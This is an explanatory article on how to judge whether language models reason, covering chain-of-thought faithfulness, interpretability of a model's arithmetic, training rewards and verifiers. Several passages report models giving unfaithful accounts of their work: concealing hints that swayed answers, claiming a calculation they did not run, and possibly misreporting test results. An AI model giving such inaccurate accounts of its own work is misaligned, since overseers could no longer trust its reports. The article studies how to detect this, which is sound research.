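# Evidence of reasoning in language models: internal computation, stated reasoning and verifiable procedures

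## Three kinds of evidence that a language model reasoned

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write out a series of steps before they answer a hard question, and people call this reasoning. The word can cover different claims. Someone who says that a model reasoned its way to an answer may mean that the network worked out intermediate results on the way, that the steps on the screen led to the answer, or only that the solution passes a check. Depending on the claim, the evidence can come from the numerical operations inside the network (the internal computation), from the text the model writes as its reasoning (the stated reasoning), or from a sequence of steps or a result that can be checked against fixed rules without trusting the model (a verifiable procedure).

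A correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model reasoned. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which the system moves from the concepts in the question to those in the answer through intermediate ones. What the system finds at each step determines the next step and when to stop. A model can score well without this search. For example, one item in a widely used test asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model whose training text contained the definition can reproduce "appeal to ignorance" from memory.

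### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, some layers move information between token positions and others transform the information at each position. The numbers the model computes at each layer and position are its activations, also called hidden states. One run through the stack is a forward pass, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes.

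Very little of a model's internal computation appears in the text it writes. The model performs billions of computations for every word, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but each pass outputs only a single token.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence within one forward pass. Writing out intermediate results loosens this limit. For example, a model multiplying 47 by 36 can first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282. Later passes can take those products from the text and need only add them to get 1,692. Nwadike and colleagues describe this as recording partial state and making later computation depend on it, which lets the number of steps grow with the difficulty of the problem. Such text is called a chain of thought (CoT). According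 to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began in 2022 as a way of prompting. Users showed a model some worked examples, or just asked it to think step by step, and its answers to simple logic and maths problems improved.

That improvement has more than one possible explanation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates the meaning of the written text, the path that the hidden states take, and serial compute, the number of computation steps that must happen one after another. Asking for written steps can change all three at once, so a gain in accuracy is not enough to tell which one caused it. Wang favours the hidden states, but only as a default working hypothesis, and accepts that the text can carry the reasoning in tasks that force the answer to depend on it.

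Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use one formula to describe both places where reasoning might happen. Given a question *x*, the model first generates a trace *z*, then samples its answer *a* from a distribution conditioned on *x* and *z*. They call the reasoning explicit if *z* is text and implicit if *z* is a series of hidden states. The formula makes a written trace an input to the answer but doesn't specify how much the trace affects it, and a model can still give the answer it would have given without the trace.

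### What training rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an early version called R1-Zero, the company had an existing model make 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored the attempts by rule. On maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that the program could compare it with the known answer. On coding problems, the program ran the model's code against a set of test cases. A program that accepts or rejects answers or steps in this way is called a verifier. Calculators, puzzle simulators and proof checkers can also serve as verifiers.

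The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group. If *r* is the reward for one attempt, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less so. Say that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The same number applies to the entire attempt. A blunder halfway through a chain that ends well gets the same encouragement as the step that rescued it.

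The method raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and the model's responses grew much longer. But the developers deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They gave a second reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. For the later R1 model, they added a third for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. None of these rewards measures whether the text accurately reports what the network computed.

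Training a model to get correct answers might still make its chains more faithful as a by-product, since a chain that helps with a hard problem may have to contain real intermediate results. In a separate study of reasoning models, Anthropic tested this by training a version of Claude on difficult maths and coding problems and rewarding correct outcomes. The model's chains more often mentioned hints that had swayed its answers, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of this sort of training favouring faithful chains were "not very high".

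### One sum, three records

The kinds of evidence can differ greatly even on a very small problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the internal computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, uses to add 36 and 59. The method approximates the network with "features", components that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and maps which features influence which others.

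They found two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near the two being added fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed another for a sum near 92. The other path tracked only last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeding one for sums ending in 5. Neither path held the answer alone, but together they determined it, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

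The researchers then asked the model in a conversation to give the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had arrived at that answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. When the researchers mapped the features behind the 95 in this conversation, they found the same set as before.

As for the sum itself, 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

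The internal record is good evidence that the network combined an estimate with a last digit. An experiment on a different text, a journal citation in which the model had to predict the year, gives this some support. The same 6-and-9 feature was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small part of the mechanism. The map is therefore too incomplete to rule out that something resembling a carry happened somewhere in the network. It also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a network could combine an estimate and a last digit this way and still get the sum wrong.

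The written explanation shows that the model can produce a correct account of column addition. As a report of how it got 95, the explanation looks wrong, or at best half right, since the network did handle the 6 and the 9 separately. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through whatever internal adjustments make its predictions correct. The explanation also came after the answer, so it cannot have helped to produce it. If the researchers had asked for the working first, the written 15 and the carried 1 would have been input to the later passes, and the model might have used the school method to reach its answer. The example is therefore evidence about explanations written after an answer, and it leaves open how well a chain written before an answer reports how the model reached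 it.

The calculator shows only whether the model's answer is correct. The model could have got the same answer from a memorised table or by a lucky guess.

### Validity and faithfulness

Validity and faithfulness are two properties of stated reasoning that are easy to confuse. Reasoning is valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the task and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A reader who knows the rules can judge validity from the text alone, but faithfulness also depends on what happened in the network. Researchers test it by methods such as changing the text to see whether the answer changes accordingly, or checking whether the text mentions something known to have influenced the answer.

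The explanation that carries the 1 is valid because every step is correct, but it seems unfaithful because the network appears to have computed the sum another way. A model that added column by column but never carried would have the opposite problem. It would get 85 for 36 + 59, and an exact account of its steps would be faithful but invalid. An explanation can also be both valid and faithful. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, which was the intermediate step given in the text. When the problem involved the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

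Some researchers define faithfulness much as this report defines validity. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic experiments, starts from a common definition of this kind, in which a chain is faithful if its intermediate step and its answer both match the correct ones. The paper notes that such a chain may still be an explanation made up after the fact. Under its stronger definition, a chain is faithful if replacing the intermediate step with a different one, even one that doesn't fit the question, changes the answer to match.

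It is hard to say how often these properties occur separately in practice. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over a thousand chains from four models, on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, nearly a quarter, and 189 of the 393 chains with wrong answers to be faithful, almost half. On one set of maths questions, the more accurate of two models (88.6% against 75.3%) also had the larger share of unfaithful chains (26% against 22%).

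The experts' labels need some care because the experts saw only the text, not the network, and judged it by outward signs, most often a skipped step. A skipped step may be a gap in the argument and reveal little about where the answer came from. The experts agreed with each other very well, but readers can agree about how a text looks and still be wrong about its origin. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead scored chains by which earlier steps the model's predictions depended on. It found no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across datasets and models, although for one model a component of the score was reliably higher when the answer was wrong. The experts' labels do show a link, since about 52% of the wrong answers had unfaithful chains, against 23% of the correct ones. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, because the experts counted a break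 in the argument as a sign of unfaithfulness, and a broken argument is also more likely to end in a wrong answer. By either measure, a correct answer does not establish that the chain before it was faithful.

Access to the evidence is also uneven. Examining activations requires the network itself, which only the developer has for most commercial models. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and the company released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outsiders could check the full proof but had only that summary of the reasoning behind it.

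| Kind of evidence | What one observes | Who can observe it | Strongest claim it supports alone | Commonest misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations, and how the output changes when researchers alter them | Anyone who has the network; for most commercial models, only the developer | On these inputs, the network computed and used a particular intermediate result | Taking a partial map for the whole mechanism |
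| Stated reasoning | The text the model writes as its reasoning | Any user, if the developer shows it; sometimes only a summary | The model can produce this argument | Reading the text as a transcript of the computation |
| Verifiable procedure | An answer, proof, program or series of steps, with a verifier's verdict | Anyone who has the output and a suitable verifier | The result, or each step checked, is correct under the stated rules | Inferring from a correct result how the model reached it |

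## Stating the claim before testing it

Researchers cannot test the claim that a model reasons until they have defined reasoning and named a result that would count against the claim. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, sum this up as "define, then measure". They object that researchers often treat a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, as if it were reasoning. One researcher may use "reasons" to mean that the model gets hard questions right, and another to mean that it applies rules one step at a time. The two researchers could agree from the same scores that the model reasons, yet believe different things about it.

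### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from memorization and comprehension, which can also produce correct answers. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before, and it tends to fail when the wording changes. Their example is the question about the "appeal to ignorance". Comprehension, in their unusual sense of the word, means answering from learned associations. It still works when the wording changes, but it doesn't need a chain of steps. In one benchmark question, Sammy wants to be where the people are, and the options for where he might go include a desert, a roadblock and "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right one.

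Their example of reasoning is a question about a flawed argument. A study finds that a special programme for children aged 3 to 5 improves their later success at school, and someone concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The question asks which of four statements best shows the flaw. Answering it requires working out what the conclusion assumes and checking each option against that assumption. The correct option is that many of the children had already received other education, which could explain their success.

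In the formal version of the definition, the system starts from an input *x* and computes a series of states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on. It chooses each operation *f*ₜ based on the state before it, so a fixed sequence of steps doesn't qualify, however long it is. A halting condition *H* equals 1 when a state meets the goal, and the search ends at the first step *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1.

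Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers, contains an example that fits this notation. A user asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The reasoning on display uses Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
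147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The states are the pairs (462, 147), (147, 21) and (21, 0). *H* equals 1 when the second number is 0, so the search ends at the third step with the answer 21. Each division needs the remainder from the previous one, and the number of divisions depends on the input. For 1071 and 21, the procedure would stop after one division. This procedure is a simple case because the kind of step never changes. In a proof or a maze, the state also determines which kind of step to try.

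Lawrence and Maasch instead define reasoning as a process of exact rule application, which can have as few as one step, and they allow the reasoner to pick its rules at random. A program that adds two-digit numbers in a fixed order meets their definition but not Nwadike and colleagues', because nothing the program finds affects what it does next. If a model searches flexibly but gets one division wrong, Nwadike and colleagues can call the process reasoning with an invalid step. Lawrence and Maasch can't, because the process is no longer exact rule application. A study that reports "reasoning errors" therefore depends on a definition that allows reasoning to contain errors.

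Under either definition, whether a question requires reasoning depends partly on the model's training. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need to search for the answer to the next problem, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern. If the question itself was in the training data, the model may remember the answer. They write that memorization and association alone can't answer their example about the school programme, but they judge this from the question. A model that had seen the question with its answer could answer it without the search.

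### Levels of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim of reasoning by how much of the process a study has exposed and checked.

- **Level 0:** The study reports only whether the final answers are correct. This measures performance on the task, and readers can compare it with other studies only if they know the prompt, the number of attempts, the token limit and the tools available.
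- **Level 1:** The study also provides the model's written steps or a log of its actions, but nobody has tested them. One can describe such a record, for example by its length, but the model may have written it to fit an answer it had already reached.
- **Level 2:** A verifier checks the steps, and the study reports how many pass. Where no mechanical check exists, people or another model can grade the steps against written criteria, which Nwadike and colleagues regard as weaker evidence.

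They recommend adding a test of faithfulness where possible, reported as the share of altered steps that change the answer as expected.

They also recommend testing whether a model adapts the length of its work to the problem. For this, the researcher cuts the model off at *K* different limits on steps or tokens, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ (here *k* = *K*), and averages its accuracy:

average = [Acc(*b*₁) + … + Acc(*b*ₖ)] / *K*

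Suppose two models both score 80% at the largest of four limits. One scores 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% as the limit rises, for an average of 50%. The other scores 60%, 70%, 80% and 80%, for an average of 72.5%. The average is higher when a model gets the answer early, so it is a poor test of search on its own. A model that had memorised every answer would score 100% even at the smallest limit and get the best possible average. Better evidence of search would be that the same model takes more steps on hard problems than on easy ones.

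A study can also reach level 2 without showing that the text affected the answer, since valid steps may not be faithful. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want the faithfulness test as well. Their levels don't count evidence from activations, so a researcher who found every intermediate result inside a network that output only its answer would still be at level 0.

### Is "inference" the better word?

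Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to the word itself. Most definitions of reasoning, in Højer's summary, come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model is a map from contexts to probabilities, which Højer writes as

κ_θ : *X* → Δ(*V*).

Here *X* is the set of token sequences short enough for the model to take as input, *V* is its vocabulary, Δ(*V*) is the set of probability distributions over that vocabulary, and θ is the set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each prediction depends only on the current input, so the model is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one.

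Højer next considers training, which adjusts the parameters until the predictions match the statistics of a body of text. That goal doesn't require the model to obey rules of logic. When a model seems to follow one, Højer attributes this to a regularity in the data that keeps the predictions roughly the same across inputs with the same logical structure. The regularity is only approximate, and Højer cites studies in which models failed at simple problems or changed their answers after irrelevant changes to the question. The same applies when the model writes a chain of thought, because it applies the same map again for each token. Højer concludes that "reasoning" in language models is no different from "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, and that researchers should call it "inference".

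The probabilistic description is correct, but it doesn't rule out a logical procedure. A program that carries out Euclid's algorithm is also a Markov process, because its next state depends only on its present one. For example, it goes from (462, 147) to (147, 21) with probability 1. Different procedures can also produce the same probabilities. Three networks could give "95" the same probability after "36 + 59 =", one by looking it up in a stored table, one by carrying a 1, and one by combining an estimate with a last digit. Højer's formula fits all three equally well, so we can't use it to determine which procedure a network uses.

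*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks some capacity because a less abstract description also fits it. For example, a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. A critic would have to show that a system of hammers and strings, or of next-token predictions, cannot carry out the process in question.

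The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places next-token prediction at the level of the problem. Engineers also know the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but training sets billions of parameters automatically. Engineers can therefore know the problem and the type of arithmetic without knowing which procedure the trained network has learned, and finding that out takes experiments on the network.

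*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives a weaker reply to this kind of reduction. It argues that, for their users, models are also joke tellers and sources of advice. That is true, but a model's uses are no better evidence of a procedure than its training goal is.

Højer is right that training does not guarantee logical consistency, so one has to test each model on each kind of task. If a model changes its answer for an irrelevant reason, that is evidence against the claim that it has a general method. But the studies Højer cites for such failures date from 2024 and 2025, so they are evidence about the models of that time. The proposed replacement term, "inference", is also ambiguous, because a reader may think of logic just as easily as of statistics. Descartes, whom Nwadike and colleagues quote, defined deduction as the inference of something that follows necessarily from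 what one already knows.

A more recent version of the objection takes into account what researchers have found inside networks. Chang and Chang (2026) title a section of *TRACE* "Why Reasoning Is Not in the Language Model", but they accept that trained models contain non-trivial intermediate structure, including signs of planning ahead. They argue that training neither requires a model to distinguish causes from associations nor certifies that it does, and that whatever structure develops is not available in a form that anyone can check, with its claims, evidence and assumptions labelled. The Redescription Fallacy doesn't affect this argument, but the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the section's title, because a process can occur without leaving a record that can be audited.

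### Reasoning in the text or inside the network

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree with the critics that models lack understanding in the demanding philosophical sense, but think that imitation can be enough for reasoning. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking out loud, tests the lines of thought it has written, corrects errors and builds on the results. Because the model gains information from its own text, they count the process as a form of reasoning, though a brittle one that lacks common sense and grounding in experience. Their case depends on the model using the text to reach its answer, which it does not do if the answer was settled before the first written step.

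Nwadike and colleagues concede that reasoning could also take place without any text. They compare this to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost the ability to speak, although other people had no access to his reasoning until a device let him communicate. Nwadike and colleagues prefer written steps partly because outsiders rarely have access to the activations, and partly because a single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Wang, who favours the hidden states, would give up that view if experiments with equal serial compute repeatedly showed that changing the text affects answers more than changing the hidden states does, or that extra computation alone explains the gains.

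OpenAI's Astra models have made the question more pressing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make the model reveal less of its "thinking". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, calls the technique "recurrent depth". The term usually refers to running activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Under the definition of reasoning as search, such a loop could count as reasoning if its intermediate results determined what happened next and when it stopped. Nwadike and colleagues note that many looped designs instead run a preset number of rounds. The written text can't show which of these a given model does.

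### Six claims in place of one

The claim that "the model reasons" is easier to test when it is split into narrower claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. In the earlier greatest common divisor example, the answer, 21, is right, and anyone can check that the three divisions are valid. Showing that the method generalizes would require testing the model on new pairs of numbers, including larger numbers and problems with unfamiliar wording.

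A researcher could test whether the text caused the answer by changing the first remainder from 147 to 149 and letting the model continue. Euclid's algorithm applied to 462 and 149 ends at 1, so a model that relies on its text should now answer 1. A model that still answers 21 either did not use the text or corrected the error, and the researcher would have to read the continuation to tell which.

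Testing whether a model discloses what influenced its answer requires a different experiment. For example, the prompt could mention that a professor thinks the answer is 21. If this sways the model, the experimenter checks whether the model's text mentions this influence. Finally, someone might claim that the network computes the remainder 147 internally. Supporting this claim requires finding activations that represent the number and showing that changing them alters the result.

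| Claim | A result that would count against it | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | A verifier rejects it | The answer and a verifier |
| The steps are valid | A step breaks a rule or contradicts another | The written steps and the rules of the task |
| The method generalizes | Accuracy drops on new cases that need the same method | Permission to run the model on many new cases; knowledge of its training data helps |
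| The text caused the answer | The answer stays the same when a step it should depend on changes | The raw text, and a way to edit it and have the model continue |
| The text discloses the influences | A factor changes the answer and the text doesn't mention it | Runs with and without the factor, and the text in question |
| The internals carry out a named computation | Altering the supposed intermediate result has no effect, or no more than an equally large random change | The network's activations, and a way to alter them |

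One of these claims can guarantee another. If every step is valid, the starting points are true and the last step states the answer, then the answer must be right. The other claims need their own evidence. It is especially easy to assume that the model used the information its text contains. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates the two with a diagram in which information flows from the prompt *P* through the chain of thought *C* to the answer *A*, and may also flow directly from *P* to *A*. A chain is sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer. It is complete if, once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. The three divisions are sufficient because anyone who reads them can give the answer, but a model that remembered 21 could have written the same lines.

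A claim also needs a scope and a threshold. For example, a researcher could predict that a particular model, without tools and with at most 2,000 tokens, will find the greatest common divisor of at least 95% of 500 new pairs of four-digit numbers. The researcher could also predict that when a remainder is altered, the model's answer will change to match in at least 80% of cases. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but choosing them beforehand prevents the researcher from counting whatever happens as a success. Wang adds that a result can support one explanation over another only if the two predict different things.

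### Which text a study judges

"The model's reasoning" may refer to the raw chain of thought, the provider's summary of it, or the explanation in the final answer. The leading companies withhold the raw chain, so their users usually see only the summary or the final explanation. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company charges for the hidden tokens and provides a summary only on request. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Google also offers summaries of what it calls the model's raw thoughts.

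At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning, and newer models return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary. The three divisions in the example above therefore come from a summary. A reader can check that they are correct but cannot tell whether Claude wrote them in that form. If a step were missing, either Claude or the summarising model could have left it out. Editing the text wouldn't reveal whether Claude relied on it, because developers send the full reasoning back in encrypted form when they continue a conversation. If the readable field was empty, the system ignores any text they put there.

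With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can compare the raw thinking text with the final answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the raw chain from one such model and notes that the company's hosted models don't offer this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts after giving models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the thinking text acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer did not. The figure was above 90% for two of the models, although cut-off outputs accounted for a small part of it for one of them. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it. A study of the final answers alone would have found much less disclosure.

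The difference matters in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Given the facts of a case, the model had to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. It worked under three sets of instructions: a basic prompt, an expert's description of the four steps the court follows, and the court's own guide to the relevant article. Three senior law students compared the model's assessments with the court's for a total of 22 cases.

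| Instructions | Hidden reasoning, mean tokens billed | Visible assessment, mean tokens | Empty summaries | Thoroughness of steps, out of 5 | Predictions matching the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 2,016 | 963 | 20% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% | 4.22 | 77% |

OpenAI billed for thousands of reasoning tokens per case, but returned none of the raw text and often left the summary empty. Raina and colleagues therefore judged only the visible assessment. They compared the hidden reasoning to notes a student makes during an exam or to a court's private deliberations. The comparison works well for the question of whether the model can write an adequate legal justification, because lawyers also examine a court's published reasons. The visible text alone exposed some faults. In a case about printouts sent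 to a prisoner, one assessment concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" calling the interference unlawful. Under the court's method, unlawful interference would have been enough for a violation, but the model moved on to the next step without finding a violation or settling whether the interference was unlawful.

The predictions are weak evidence of legal reasoning, since always answering "violation" would also have been right 77% of the time. Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation between how thorough an assessment was and whether its prediction was correct (*r* = 0.08), and conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for reasoning quality. With only 22 cases and most ratings near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. It also can't show whether the model reached its predictions by working through the four steps. Testing that would require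 GPT-5.4's raw chain of thought or activations, which only OpenAI has.

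## Checking answers and steps with an outside verifier

How much a verifier's approval is worth depends on what the verifier compares, because every kind of check lets some errors through.

### What each check lets through

The simplest check compares the final answer with a known one, so it accepts lucky guesses. iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school maths problems, does its arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. There are 23 possible answers, but a program that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM because the program that generates the problems records which quantities each step needs, which lets software check the steps as well as the answer.

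In one of their problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The correct solution finds 3 + 18 = 21 manatees per marsh, and therefore 21 salivary glands per manatee. Each manatee then has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23. Multiplying 16 by the 21 manatees gives 336, so the answer is 14 modulo 23.

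A calculator can confirm each of these sums. But suppose a model adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees instead of to the number of salivary glands. There are 21 of each, so the calculator still confirms the sum even though the step uses the wrong quantity. The iGSM checker rejects the step because it also compares each step's inputs with those the problem requires.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). The checker couldn't parse the text of 352 of those 750 solutions. In another 377, a step used the wrong inputs but the arithmetic was correct, so recomputing it would not have revealed the error.

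The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a model is asked for a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and it writes one that just divides the larger number by the smaller and returns the remainder. The program correctly gives 4 for 12 and 8, 5 for 15 and 10, and 3 for 9 and 6, but for 1071 and 462 it returns 147 instead of 21. Random tests would soon expose this mistake, but thousands of them can miss a fault that affects only a few unusual inputs.

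A puzzle simulator can check every move because the rules of a puzzle cover every possible move. For a maze, it checks that each move goes from one free square to an adjacent one and that the last move reaches the goal. It accepts both winding paths and the shortest one unless it also measures length.

Models that run commands or search the web leave a log of their tool calls. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying the calls to check whether the model described its work accurately. If a model writes that all its tests passed, a replay may show that two of them failed. The replay can't show that the tests were sensible or that the model used the results, and its result may differ if a file or web page has changed. Wang still considers these logs more informative than ordinary chains of thought, because the actions are explicit and the outcome depends on them more directly.

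A formal proof gets the strictest check because a program confirms every inference in it. A legal assessment or medical opinion can't be checked this way, so people or another model have to grade it against a written rubric. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are valid, and a model judge accepts 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. It will accept 57 valid solutions and 8 invalid ones, for a total of 65, which is more than the 60 that are valid. Researchers can estimate these error rates by giving the judge solutions with planted mistakes.

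Human judges also make mistakes. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with people who could not check a model's answers themselves. Participants who saw the model's reasoning text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than those who saw only the answer.

### Counting valid steps

Nwadike and colleagues define two measures for a set of *N* solutions. Solution *j* has *T*ⱼ steps, and *v*ⱼₜ is 1 if step *t* passes the verifier and 0 if it fails.

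SVR = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (1/*T*ⱼ) Σₜ *v*ⱼₜ

VSR = (1/*N*) Σⱼ Πₜ *v*ⱼₜ

The step validity rate (SVR) is the share of valid steps in each solution, averaged over the solutions. The verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. For example, if three solutions have 4 of 4, 9 of 10 and 3 of 6 valid steps, the SVR is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.8. The VSR is 1/3, because only the first solution has no invalid steps.

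The gap between the two measures grows as solutions get longer. If each step has a 98% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that every step in a 20-step solution is valid is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 100 steps it is about 13%, although the SVR is still 98%.

Real errors are rarely independent. A verifier can count every later step that uses a wrong value as invalid. It will count none of them as invalid if it checks only whether each step follows from the ones before. This choice affects the SVR but not the VSR, which is 0 for that solution either way. For this reason, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that solve mazes, classifies each invalid solution by its first error.

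Neither measure includes the final answer, so a study has to report accuracy separately. The iGSM checker, for instance, doesn't test which operation combines the inputs, so a solution that adds two quantities where it should multiply them can pass as valid despite a wrong answer.

Developers can also use step checks in training. DeepSeek's method gives every part of an attempt the same credit, while step-level supervision credits each step separately, so training can discourage one bad step in an otherwise good solution. This requires labels for individual steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large dataset of such labels for competition maths problems. A process reward model learns from these labels to score new steps. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, such models make reasoning text a bit more consistent from one step to the next, but developers have used them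 less since DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with rewards for the answer alone.

### Programs that compute the answer

Another approach is to compute the answer directly from the model's steps. Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided prompting in 2022. The model writes its reasoning as a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT (2023) extended the idea to other formal languages, including the input language of planning software.

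One benchmark question describes a 60-foot dolphin with 16 remoras attached to it, each 12 inches long. A quarter of the remoras leave, and the model has to give the combined length of the rest as a percentage of the dolphin's length. It might write:

remaining = 16 * (1 - 1/4)
feet = remaining * 12 / 12
answer = 100 * feet / 60

The interpreter computes 12 remoras, 12 feet and 20%. These lines certainly caused the answer, since the interpreter ran nothing else. But the model could still have translated the question into the wrong program. If it counts the remoras that left instead of the ones that stayed, it may write 16 * 1/4 in the first line. The program then runs without an error and returns 6.7%.

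Running the program doesn't explain how the model came to write it, either. A model that remembered the question could write a program that only prints 20, and this program would also cause the answer.

### A machine-checked proof

Proofs in ordinary language can look convincing and still be wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on open problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". A stricter test is to write both the theorem and the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and have a small program called the kernel check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

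*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains a Lean proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced together with Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. The problem is one of hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Sothanaphan describes it as the first of them regarded as fully resolved by an AI system autonomously.

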